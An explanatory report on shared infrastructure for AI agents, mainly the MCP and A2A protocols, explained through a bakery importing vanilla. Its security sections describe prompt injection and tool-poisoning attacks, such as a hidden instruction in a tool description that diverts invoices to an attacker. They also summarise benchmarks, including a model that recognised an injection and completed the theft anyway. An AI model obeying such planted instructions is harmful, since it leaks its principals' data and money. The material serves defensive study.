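# Shared identity, memory and communication protocols for AI agents, and their safety implications

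## What shared agent infrastructure is and why it is being built

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through software, over several steps, towards a goal. For example, an agent can pick a flight to Lisbon, fill in the form and buy the ticket, rather than just describe the flights as a chatbot would. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Shared agent infrastructure is the set of protocols and services, outside any one agent, that many agents use to identify themselves, communicate, remember or transact. A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of the messages that programs exchange. Browsers and websites from thousands of makers work together because they all follow the same protocol, HTTP.

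AI agents do not yet have settled shared standards, but two protocols have the widest backing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets one agent find another, give it a task and receive the result.

### A bakery's order

A bakery owner who wants vanilla from Madagascar might give a purchasing agent a budget of €2,000 and leave the arrangements to it. The purchasing agent finds a supplier and hires a freight agent, run by a different company, to import the goods. The freight agent checks a customs database for the duty and required paperwork. Nobody at the bakery has met anybody at the freight company, and the two agents may well run on models from rival laboratories.

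The agents first need a way to exchange work. The purchasing agent has to state the weight, origin and deadline in a form the freight agent can process. Shipping takes weeks, so the freight agent also needs a way to report progress or ask questions. A2A is meant for this link between the two agents, and MCP for the link between the freight agent and the customs database.

Each side also has to know who the other is. A message that opens with the freight company's name proves very little, since anyone can type a name. The freight company also wants to know that the order comes from a real bakery that will pay the invoice.

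Even a firm answer to that question does not settle what each agent may do. The owner has agreed to spend up to €2,000 on this shipment, but not to a year's contract. She may or may not be willing to let the freight agent file a customs declaration in her name, or pass the job to a third agent she has never heard of.

Each agent also keeps a memory of the deal. The purchasing agent might record that the vanilla came two days late, which would help the bakery next time. The freight agent might record that the bakery would pay up to €2,000, which the freight company could use to price the next job at €1,990. Whether the bakery's owner can see, correct or delete the freight agent's entry depends on who runs the memory store.

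Two companies can settle all this privately with custom code, but they must do it again for each new partner. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) reported that every new data source needed its own custom connection, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the same problem between agents, where each new pairing of frameworks required new integration code. Ten AI applications and forty tools need up to 400 connectors if every pair gets its own, but 50 if everyone writes to one standard. Twenty companies with one agent each make 190 possible pairs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), MCP co-creator David Soria Parra told a developers' conference in April 2026 that people had adopted the protocol to avoid writing the same integrations over and over.

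That argument is about cost, which is probably the main reason companies have adopted these protocols so quickly. There is a separate argument based on safety.

### Why training the agent is not enough

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the safety argument at length. It defines agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are designed to shape how agents interact with the world and affect it. The paper contrasts this with system-level interventions, which change the agent itself through further training, better prompts or cleaner training data. Its analogy is road safety, where countries combine driver training, a system-level intervention, with infrastructure such as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

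Good training is not enough on its own. Even if the freight company has trained its agent carefully, the bakery cannot inspect that training. Developers also do not know how to make a model fully robust against hostile input. Before handing over money, a cautious business may therefore want a certificate, an insurance policy or the name of a legal person it can hold to account. A well-trained agent may also still do badly among agents that other companies trained differently, and a fraudster who runs his own agent will not want to train it to behave.

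Chan and colleagues sort the remedies into three functions. Attribution ties an action to a particular agent and, where needed, to a person or company. Interaction covers tools for shaping agents' dealings as they happen: separate channels for agent traffic, points where a human can step in, and devices such as escrow that hold both sides to a bargain. Response means detecting harm and undoing it. In the bakery's case, attribution would show which company's agent booked the wrong ship, a human check might have stopped the booking, and a rollback would cancel it.

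The same tools can put pressure on agents that lack safeguards. Browsers warn users about sites that don't use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could similarly warn agents away from counterparties that lack certain protections. Those counterparties can do less damage if other agents refuse to deal with them.

They exclude memory systems and cloud computing from their definition because they consider both part of an agent's basic operation. This is reasonable for notes that an agent keeps for itself. But when several companies' agents read and write the same store, an entry by one agent can change what another does, so the store belongs with shared infrastructure for the same reason that a common message format does.

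The paper is a proposal and a research agenda. It offers no experiment showing that infrastructure reduces harm, and it lists serious difficulties. An identity scheme is useless to the bakery if the freight company's software cannot read it, and a dominant firm may profit from keeping its scheme incompatible with everyone else's. A bad standard can also stay in use after its flaws are known. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other what routes they have for internet traffic. The protocol has no means of verifying these claims. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that wanted to block YouTube at home accidentally sent out routing information that brought YouTube down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version, because each gains little by moving before the others do.

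Some people in the industry go further than Chan and colleagues, who regard the two kinds of intervention as complementary. Alex Salazar, who runs the software company Arcade, argued at the April conference that nobody can trust an agent to enforce its own policies, because the model's reasoning may be wrong and the controls around it have to be right every time. He has a point about enforcement, but such controls only stop an agent from doing what it isn't permitted to do. An agent with a sound identity and valid permission can still spend €1,900 of the owner's money on the wrong kind of vanilla, and the bakery still depends on the quality of the agent to avoid that mistake.

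### Keys, signatures, tokens and injected instructions

Most of this infrastructure rests on a few tools that are much older than AI agents.

A key pair is two mathematically related values that a program generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Anyone with the public key can check signatures made with the private key, but today's computers would take impossibly long to calculate the private key from the public one.

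The main use of a key pair here is the digital signature. The freight company's software uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of a quote, then attaches it to the quote. The purchasing agent's software checks the quote and signature using the public key. If someone has changed the price from €600 to €900 on the way, the check fails. If it passes, the bakery knows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, though that could be a thief who copied the key. Somebody still has to vouch that the key belongs to the freight company, and the signature doesn't show whether the price is fair.

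An access token is a short-lived digital pass that lets software use a service within stated limits. For example, the customs service might issue the freight agent a token that is good for one hour and only for looking up duties. Revoking a key, credential or token means canceling it before it expires. With the common kind of token, the service checks the token but not who is using it, so a stolen one works until it expires or someone revokes it. Chan and colleagues also point out that each token in OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software access, belongs to a single service, so a customs token cannot be used to link what the freight agent did at customs with what it did elsewhere.

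These tools do little to prevent prompt injection, an attack in which the model wrongly treats text in the material an agent reads as an instruction. A language model receives its principal's orders and the documents it is working on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A quote from a dishonest freight company could contain, in white letters on a white page, an instruction for any AI reader to approve the price and send the deposit to a different account. The signature on that quote and the token the purchasing agent then used to pay would both be valid. Chan and colleagues think interfaces designed for agents would leave less room for hidden text than web pages designed for people do, but they expect injection through ordinary text to remain possible.

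### Degrees of decentralisation

Builders of identity systems often call them decentralised, but the word covers at least four separate questions: who issues the names, who stores the records, who runs the servers, and who writes the standard. The answers can differ within one system. With email, anyone may run a mail server and an open standards body writes the rules, but the addresses depend on the domain name system, which has a single root.

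The Agent Name Service (ANS), a newer project, gives each agent a name under a web domain that its operator owns. The names therefore also depend on the domain name system, and an operator who loses the domain loses the agent's name. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, every registration goes into a public log. Outsiders can use the log to spot false entries, but they don't control it. The service that receives an agent's request checks the agent's identity itself and decides what the agent may do. The project's steering committee, which oversees the standard, starts with five seats, three of them held by people from GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names. An election must follow within twelve months, after which the charter bars any one company from holding half the seats or more.

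So ANS is fairly decentralised in who does the checking, but hardly at all in who issues the names. On paper, it will soon become more decentralised in who writes the rules. Other systems called decentralised may be so in only one of the four respects. This applies even to decentralised identifiers (DIDs), names that a holder controls with a private key, because some types depend on a central body more than others.

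### From KQML to the Agentic AI Foundation

Researchers wanted a common language for software agents three decades before the current models existed. In the early 1990s, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Each KQML message was labelled with the kind of act it performed, such as asking a question. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards consortium, produced a successor, which developers used into the 2000s through toolkits such as JADE. Both languages standardised the acts but left the content of messages to each system. Two agents could understand each other only if their builders had already agreed on an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things they might discuss, so agents for a bakery and a freight company would have needed a shared definition of a pallet.

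Language models have removed much of that burden, because an agent that reads ordinary prose can work out what a pallet is. Newer protocols can therefore standardise the message format and leave much of the interpretation of the content to the model. This flexibility also exposes agents to prompt injection. A FIPA agent would not have followed an instruction that appeared in a cargo description, because it could not understand the text.

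Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*) and within three months donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as partners in the new project. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated MCP to it. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*).

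Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* explains that A2A moved in August from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to its specialist body for agents. This was a small change, because Google had already handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation fourteen months earlier. It does mean that one foundation now hosts both of the leading protocols.

### How much use the protocols get

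The adoption figures are large, and nearly all come from organisations with a stake in the protocols. The MCP maintainers' release notice of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main MCP software development kits, the packages of code that programmers use to add MCP to their products. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the monthly figure at over 400 million, four times more than at the start of the year. The two monthly figures are compatible if one is a rounded milestone and the other a more recent count, but neither notice explains its counting method.

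Download counts are a poor guide to use. OpenAI's kit for building agents and LangChain, a popular programming framework, both install MCP automatically, so a developer who installs either one adds to the count without necessarily using MCP. Automated systems that reinstall their software for every test can add to the count many times a day.

A few counts of actual calls are available, and they are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls reached 98 times their January level by August. It gives no January figure, so the total could be small or very large, and OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's access to such tools over the same months. Resend, one of the services that agents call, passed a million calls in one month. At the April conference, engineers from Uber described more than 1,500 agents active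 each month and over 60,000 agent runs a week, with the agents using MCP to reach the company's internal services. This is large-scale use, but it is mostly a company's agents calling the company's own systems, where questions of identity and trust are far easier than they are for the bakery.

Joining the Agentic AI Foundation shows an interest in the standards but does not commit a member to running any agents. Membership rose from fewer than 40 organisations at the launch to 247 on 13 August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and to 305 on 22 October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The members include banks, software companies, universities, the Gates Foundation and the American standards institute NIST.

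The figure usually given for A2A is "over 150 organizations", which the foundation describes as backers. The foundation does not say how many agents exchange work over the protocol, or how often they do so between companies. Its closest example to the bakery's situation comes from mobile phones. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call in WeChat. The foundation says this arrangement requires dual authorisation.

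## How an agent connects to tools and data

Before the freight company can quote the bakery a price, its agent needs to look up the import duty on vanilla from Madagascar in the customs service's database. A language model only takes in and produces text, so other software has to send its query to the database and return the result, an exchange that MCP standardises.

### One question to the customs database

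In MCP's terms, the freight company's program that runs the agent is the host. It contains a client, a component that handles traffic with one server. The server is a program at the customs service that sits in front of the database and offers tools, meaning operations that a model can request. Suppose it offers two, `lookup_tariff` and `file_declaration`. The call then goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
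2. The server returns its list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary prose and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. For `lookup_tariff` these might be a commodity code and a country of origin.
3. The host copies the entries into the model's context, the text the model works from, next to the freight company's instructions and the bakery's order.
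4. The model reads all this, picks `lookup_tariff` and writes out the arguments.
5. The client sends them to the server as a `tools/call` request.
6. The server queries the database and returns the result.
7. The host adds the result to the context, and the model goes on with the quote.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model decides which tool to use and when, unless the host's developers require a person to approve its choice.

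The request in step 5 looks roughly like this, without the access token and a few routine headers:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: lookup_tariff
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "lookup_tariff",
    "arguments": { "code": "090510", "origin": "MG" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
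      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "freight-agent", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `POST /mcp` | Sends the message to the server's single MCP address |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Repeat the operation and the tool's name outside the body |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | States which version of MCP the message follows |
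| `jsonrpc` | States the version of JSON-RPC, the older message format on which MCP builds |
| `id` | Lets the client match the reply to the request |
| `method` | States the operation, here a tool call |
| `name`, `arguments` | Give the tool and the values the model chose |
| `protocolVersion` | Repeats the MCP version inside the body |
| `clientInfo` | Gives the name and version of the client software |
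| `clientCapabilities` | Lists the optional features the client supports, here none |

The name in `clientInfo` is only a claim, since any program can put any name there.

The reply has the same `id` and a `resultType` of `complete`. Its `content` field holds text for the model, such as a sentence giving the duty and the certificate the importer needs. The `structuredContent` field can hold the same facts as labelled values that ordinary software can process. If the model sent a code that doesn't exist, the server sets `isError` to true and explains the problem in the text so the model can try again with a correct one.

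### The revision of 28 July 2026

Descriptions of MCP from 2025 cover an older design, in which the client opened with a handshake to exchange versions and capabilities with the server. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client attached to every later message. If a service ran many copies of its server, the session tied the client to the copy that had issued the ID, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions. The new version drops both the handshake and the session, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). Each request now carries what a server needs to interpret it, so any copy can answer. A client can send an optional `server/discover` request to learn in advance what a server supports.

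Some jobs still take several calls. To file a declaration, the freight agent might create a draft, add the vanilla to it and then submit it. The server can return a handle from the first call, such as `decl_7f3a`, which the model includes as an ordinary argument in later calls. The release notice from Model Context Protocol (2026) claims that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from tool to tool, but gives no measurements. However, text that hijacks the model could also make it pass the handle to a stranger. The specification advises servers with a login to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

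The customs server may also need more information during a call, such as the bakery's importer number. It used to send a request to the client over a connection that stayed open. Now it ends the call with a reply whose `resultType` is `input_required`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the reply lists the server's questions and may include `requestState`, a string in which the server stores its progress on the unfinished job. The client gets the answers, from a person if necessary, and resends the original call with a new `id`, the answers and the unchanged string.

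Because the string has passed through the client, the server must treat it as if an attacker had written it. If the string affects permissions or access, the server must protect it against tampering. A client could still send the same valid string twice, so a server that collects a fee must itself make sure it collects only once. Servers may ask such questions only while handling a client's call. According to the May announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), every prompt a user sees should therefore trace back to something the user or the agent started.

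The routing headers repeat parts of the body so that a gateway, a checkpoint between a company's agents and outside servers, can act on a request without reading the body. The freight company could let `lookup_tariff` through and hold back `file_declaration` until an employee approves it. A dishonest client might then write one name in the header and the other in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to compare the header with the body and reject the request if they differ. It also advises gateways that enforce rules this way to reject traffic in older protocol versions, which did not require the comparison.

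Tool lists now come with caching hints, which help reduce traffic. The field `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` specifies whether a shared cache may serve the list to other users. The Model Context Protocol proposal for this change describes the lifetime as an estimate and lets a server change its tools, including their descriptions, before the time is up.

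The revision also deprecates three features. Roots lets a client tell a server which files and folders to work in, Sampling lets a server use the client's model, and Logging lets a server send diagnostic messages to the client. All three will keep working for at least a year. New servers should take file locations as ordinary arguments, call a model provider directly and send their logs to standard monitoring tools. Long jobs have moved to an optional extension called Tasks, in which the server returns a task handle and the client checks back later.

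Most of this makes large services easier to run, but very little of it affects what a hostile server can write to a model.

### Well-formed messages with hostile contents

The client can check that the duty in the customs server's result is a number, but not that it is the right number. If the real duty is 0% and the server returns 12%, the message passes the check, and the freight agent quotes the bakery too high a price. Ordinary web services have the same limitation, which companies manage by choosing their suppliers carefully. The risk is greater when a language model reads the result, because the message may also contain a prompt injection.

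*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes three points at which text from a server reaches the model. The model reads the tool's description while it plans, the notes on each argument while it fills in the call, and the result while it decides what to do next. The description can be any length and contain anything, and the common frameworks (code libraries for building agents) pass it to the model word for word. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, traces this weakness to the mixing of context, metadata and instructions "without strong isolation". Older middleware, by contrast, separated the transport of data from its execution.

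The specification directs clients to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, unless they trust the server. This rule is sensible, but it offers limited protection because a model must read what a tool is for before choosing it. Some text from the server therefore has to enter the model's context even when the client does not trust the server.

In a tool poisoning attack, an attacker plants hostile instructions in a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs publicised the attack in April 2025, with demonstrations against the Claude desktop application and the code editor Cursor. Suppose the freight company has also connected its agent to a free currency converter. The converter's description explains how to convert euros, but also includes a false rule about where to send invoices. The model reads that description at the start of every job, including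 jobs that don't involve currency. When it later emails the bakery's invoice, it uses the company's real email tool but sends the invoice to the attacker's address.

The converter never runs in this example, so its logs would show nothing. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed all the attacks in *MCPTox* this way, partly because a call to a familiar tool arouses less suspicion and partly because a company would probably restrict what a new, unknown tool may do. They found that a poisoned description works best when it contains the action, a condition that triggers it and a plausible reason for it. Attacks from earlier benchmarks contained only the action, and almost none succeeded when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions.

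An honest description can also become malicious later, which security researchers call a rug pull. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a user approves a wallpaper tool, and its provider then modifies it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The tool keeps its name and version number. A typical client does not recheck the full definition before each call, so the user sees no new request for approval.

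The July revision does not close this gap. A server may change its list at any time and should notify clients that have subscribed to these changes, but the rules on tools do not require a notified client to ask the user again. A dishonest server can also fail to send the notice.

### How often the attacks succeed

Wang and colleagues ran the first large test, with 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. In each trial, they put a poisoned tool into the model's instructions alongside a server's genuine tools, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded which tool it chose and with what arguments. They count 1,348 test cases, although their breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. The attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid responses across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused outright most often, but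 did so less than 3% of the time.

This experiment measured the models' choices rather than any resulting damage, because each trial ended once the model had written its tool call. The scoring was also strict in counting a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack because it wasn't stealthy. Every model tested is now old. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better, but later results make that hard to accept as a general rule.

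In a newer experiment, Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools run. They tested 18 models against 45 attack scenarios in 12 set-ups (11 frameworks and the OpenAI interface used directly), for a total of 9,720 combinations. A decoy server recorded whether stolen data arrived. They report that attacks succeeded in 2,113 combinations, or 22.9%, which implies about 9,200 usable results rather than the full 9,720.

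That 22.9% includes outcomes of very different severity. In roughly two thirds of the successes, the evidence was that the agent had sent a tool call the attacker wanted. In 23.0% it had contacted the attacker's server, and in 12.1% the decoy received a planted secret. Theft of a secret was therefore proven in just under 3% of the usable results, which is still a high rate for software with access to a company's email.

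The attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 combinations and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the theft anyway, so recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it.

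The choice of framework made little difference to how often tool-poisoning attacks succeeded. Nine frameworks had success rates between 23% and 26%, a spread no wider than chance would produce. Two others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which reduced its rate to 16.6%, and limits on what AG2 could execute reduced its rate to 4.6%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all twelve set-ups and found no defence built against tool poisoning. They filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected them all.

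Both papers describe MCP as it was before July 2026. Their results should still apply, because the server still provides the description and the host passes it to the model.

The low rates for the best models should be read with some caution. Shaikh and Montaruli used fixed scenarios that build largely on published techniques, while a real attacker can keep adjusting the text until something works. They cite AdapTools, an attack system that adapts its prompts and choice of tools and reached 2.13 times the success rate of fixed attacks. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested a variant of MCP for web browsers on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results varied widely by model for the five attacks that depended on the wording of a description, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted three of them completely. Other attacks exploited the protocol itself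 and needed no persuasive text, so a model's ability to recognize hostile text did not help much. These succeeded on average at least 94% of the time, about as often as with older models.

Users may not notice an attack, because the agent can still do what they asked. For example, it could order a bakery's vanilla while sending a copy of the invoice to an attacker. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) ran 32 poisoning cases five times each on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the code-injection cases, the attacks succeeded 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The agents also completed the user's request in at least 96% of runs, which suggests that watching for failed jobs would miss most of these attacks. The models are old and the set of cases is small, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to current systems.

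### Defences and their gaps

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of MCP defences, found that researchers usually propose defences in isolation and developers apply them unevenly. The gaps below suggest that a company needs several defences at once.

Software can scan a tool's description for suspicious wording before the model sees it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that carries out the checks security guides recommend. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios, but also 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). An attacker who knows which patterns a scanner looks for can word a description to avoid them. Scanning descriptions also doesn't catch hostile text in tool results or attacks through images. In tests on four models of the GPT-4 generation, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) found that attacks through multi-modal input succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for tool poisoning.

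A trained detector can analyze the whole exchange instead of searching for fixed patterns. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tested one called MCIP, a classifier trained on examples of risky tool use. With MCIP, the agents' overall score, averaged over twelve types of attack, rose only slightly, and the detector blocked too much legitimate work.

To **pin a tool's description**, the client stores a fingerprint of the tool's full definition when someone approves it. The fingerprint is a short value that changes if anyone alters the text. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it compares fingerprints and asks for approval again if they differ. This check needs few resources and should stop the simple version of a rug pull, but none of the twelve set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli examined had it, so their experiment didn't measure its effect. Pinning doesn't help if the description was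 already hostile when the user approved it, or if the provider changes the program behind the tool but not the description, as with the wallpaper tool.

**Approved servers.** A company can let its agents connect only to vetted servers. Anthropic lists over 950 MCP servers in the connectors directory for its Claude products, and a freight company could keep a much shorter list. Some restriction seems necessary, because a survey that Shaikh and Montaruli cite found that 40.55% of 7,973 remote MCP servers had no login. But an approved server often passes on text from unvetted people. For example, even if the customs service is honest, its database may hold a cargo description that a dishonest exporter typed in.

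**Gateways.** The Agentic AI Foundation promotes the new headers as a way to apply policy without reading the body of each request. A gateway rule still applies when the model has been fooled, which is its main advantage over defences that rely on the model's judgement. AG2's 4.6% is some indication of what such limits could do, although AG2's limits were inside the framework and not designed for security.

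A gateway that reads only the tool's name cannot stop the invoice attack, because the freight agent is supposed to send email. The gateway would also have to check the recipient. MCP now lets a server mark simple arguments for copying into headers, which would make that check easier, but the server's developer decides which arguments to mark. The specification also advises against marking sensitive arguments, such as passwords and personal data, because everyone along the route can read the headers. The gateway has to open the message body to check those.

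**User confirmation.** The specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse any tool call, and that the client show the arguments before sending them. A clerk at the freight company who saw a strange address on the bakery's invoice might well refuse the call. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Shaikh and Montaruli had a person confirm calls, so their results do not show how often that would happen. A clerk who approves a hundred calls a day will probably stop reading them. Approving the tool's description at the start is an even weaker safeguard, because an attacker can write instructions in characters that reach the model but do not appear on the screen.

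**Separating trusted from untrusted text.** A host can mark text from outside and instruct the model to treat it only as information, but those marks are themselves just more text in the model's input. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports an experiment by Singh and Mittal in which a defence of this general kind, which transforms the prompt, helped some models and hurt others. They compared it with neutral text of equal length and attributed 73% to 86% of the effect to the content of the added text rather than its structure. Developers therefore have to test such a defence on the exact model they use, and again after every upgrade.

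The choice of model had by far the largest measured effect on whether attacks succeeded. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, the success rate ranged from about one attack in two to one in 250 depending on the model, while most changes of framework barely affected it. The freight company chooses the model. The bakery, whose invoice and money are at stake, has no say in the choice and may never learn which model read the customs data.

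## How one agent finds another and gives it work

Looking up an import duty takes one question and one answer, but arranging the import takes longer because the freight agent may have to ask for details, wait for a shipping line and then make an offer. A2A covers this longer kind of exchange. Version 1.0, dated 12 March 2026, changed many field names and rules. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong in its details.

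### A request for a freight quote

Suppose the purchasing agent already has the freight company's domain, `freight.example`. Its software asks that domain for the file `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, the standard place for an A2A agent card. A shortened card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Freight Quote Agent",
  "description": "Quotes and books small imports.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
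    { "url": "https://agent.freight.example/a2a/v1",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://agent.freight.example/a2a/json",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": { "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
      "openIdConnectUrl":
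        "https://freight.example/.well-known/openid-configuration" } }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json", "application/pdf"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "import-quote", "name": "Import quote",
      "description": "Prices a shipment, with customs paperwork.",
      "tags": ["freight", "customs"] }
  ],
  "signatures": [
    { "protected": "eyJhbGciOi...", "signature": "QFdkNLNs..." }
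  ]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` list gives the agent's addresses in the freight company's order of preference. Each entry names a binding, the technical format for sending messages. The three standard bindings are JSON-RPC, plain HTTP with JSON, and gRPC, a compact binary format. The purchasing agent's software uses the first entry it supports. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent to provide the same functions through every binding it offers, so the choice does not affect the deal.

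A request can also fail because the two agents use different versions of A2A. A client states its A2A version with each request, and the server must treat a missing version as 0.3, the previous release. If the freight agent supports only 1.0, an older client gets an error. Mixed versions will probably be common for a while. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare notes that the JavaScript development kit reached 1.0 only on 22 July, four months after the standard.

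The card also states how a client must log in, but A2A leaves the two companies to arrange the login themselves. A bakery that has never dealt with the freight company may therefore have to open an account before its agent can ask for anything.

The purchasing agent then sends a message. A message consists of parts, each of which holds text, a file, a link or structured data. Here, one part could be a sentence asking for a quote for 8 kg of vanilla from Toamasina by 14 December, and another could give the same facts as labelled values. The freight agent may reply to a simple question with a message of its own. For a longer job it creates a task, gives it an ID and reports its state, which is one of nine:

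| State | Meaning | Can the task go on? |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The freight agent has acknowledged the request | Yes |
| `WORKING` | It is preparing the quote | Yes |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | It needs more information, such as a pickup address | Yes, after an answer |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | It needs a login or an approval | Yes, once it has one |
| `COMPLETED` | It has finished | No |
| `FAILED` | An error ended the work | No |
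| `CANCELED` | The task ended early at someone's request | No |
| `REJECTED` | The freight agent declined the job | No |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | Unclear |

Suppose the request left out the supplier's address. The freight agent moves the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches a question. The purchasing agent answers with a new message that carries the same task ID, and the work continues. The freight agent looks up the duty through MCP, prices the job and returns the result as an artifact, A2A's name for the output of a task. The finished task might then contain:

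```json
{
  "id": "task-81c4",
  "contextId": "ctx-vanilla",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [
    { "artifactId": "quote-1",
      "name": "Freight quote",
      "parts": [
        { "data": { "price": 600, "currency": "EUR",
                    "delivery": "2026-12-11" },
          "mediaType": "application/json" },
        { "url": "https://freight.example/quotes/81c4.pdf",
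          "filename": "quote.pdf", "mediaType": "application/pdf" }
      ] }
  ]
}
```

A completed task accepts no more messages. If the bakery wants a cheaper, slower option, its agent starts a new task and can reuse the `contextId`, which groups the tasks in one conversation.

By default, the first call stays open until the task ends or needs input. That is fine for a quote that takes five seconds, but a gateway may cut off a call that lasts twenty minutes. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply, then check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates if the server supports them, or register a web address to which the freight agent sends each change. Registering an address suits a shipment that takes weeks, but it lets the client choose an address that the freight agent's software will contact, so the specification advises servers to refuse addresses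 inside private networks.

Some of A2A's looser rules matter once money is involved. If the connection drops and the purchasing agent resends its message, the freight agent may recognise the duplicate by its message ID, but A2A doesn't require it to. This could result in two shipments if the message was a booking rather than a request for a quote. Before resending, a careful client would check its existing tasks, using the list operation added in version 1.0. A request to cancel a task may also fail, for instance because the freight agent has already finished it.

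The freight agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history. It may not keep a message in which it made a promise about insurance, so the bakery should keep its own copy and ask for important terms to be put in the artifact.

### Why the other agent is opaque

A2A assumes that each agent is opaque to the other. The purchasing agent sees the freight agent's card, messages, task states and artifacts, but not its model, memory, tools or plans. This makes it much easier for separate companies to work together. The freight company can keep its pricing method secret and replace its model without asking customers to change their software.

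Opacity also hides most of what the bakery might want to check. The `COMPLETED` status is the freight agent's own report of its work. The protocol does not show whether the agent looked up the duty or invented it, whether a person read the quote, whether a third agent did the job, or where the freight company stored the bakery's budget. The version number on the card doesn't help much, because the freight company sets it and could change the model without changing the number.

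The bakery can ask for evidence as part of the job. For example, the quote could come with the customs service's reply, preferably signed by the customs service. A2A can carry such a document, but the agents have to agree on it themselves.

### Signing and checking an agent card

The purchasing agent sends its order to the address on the card, so a false card could divert the deal. Version 1.0 lets the freight company sign its card and specifies how.

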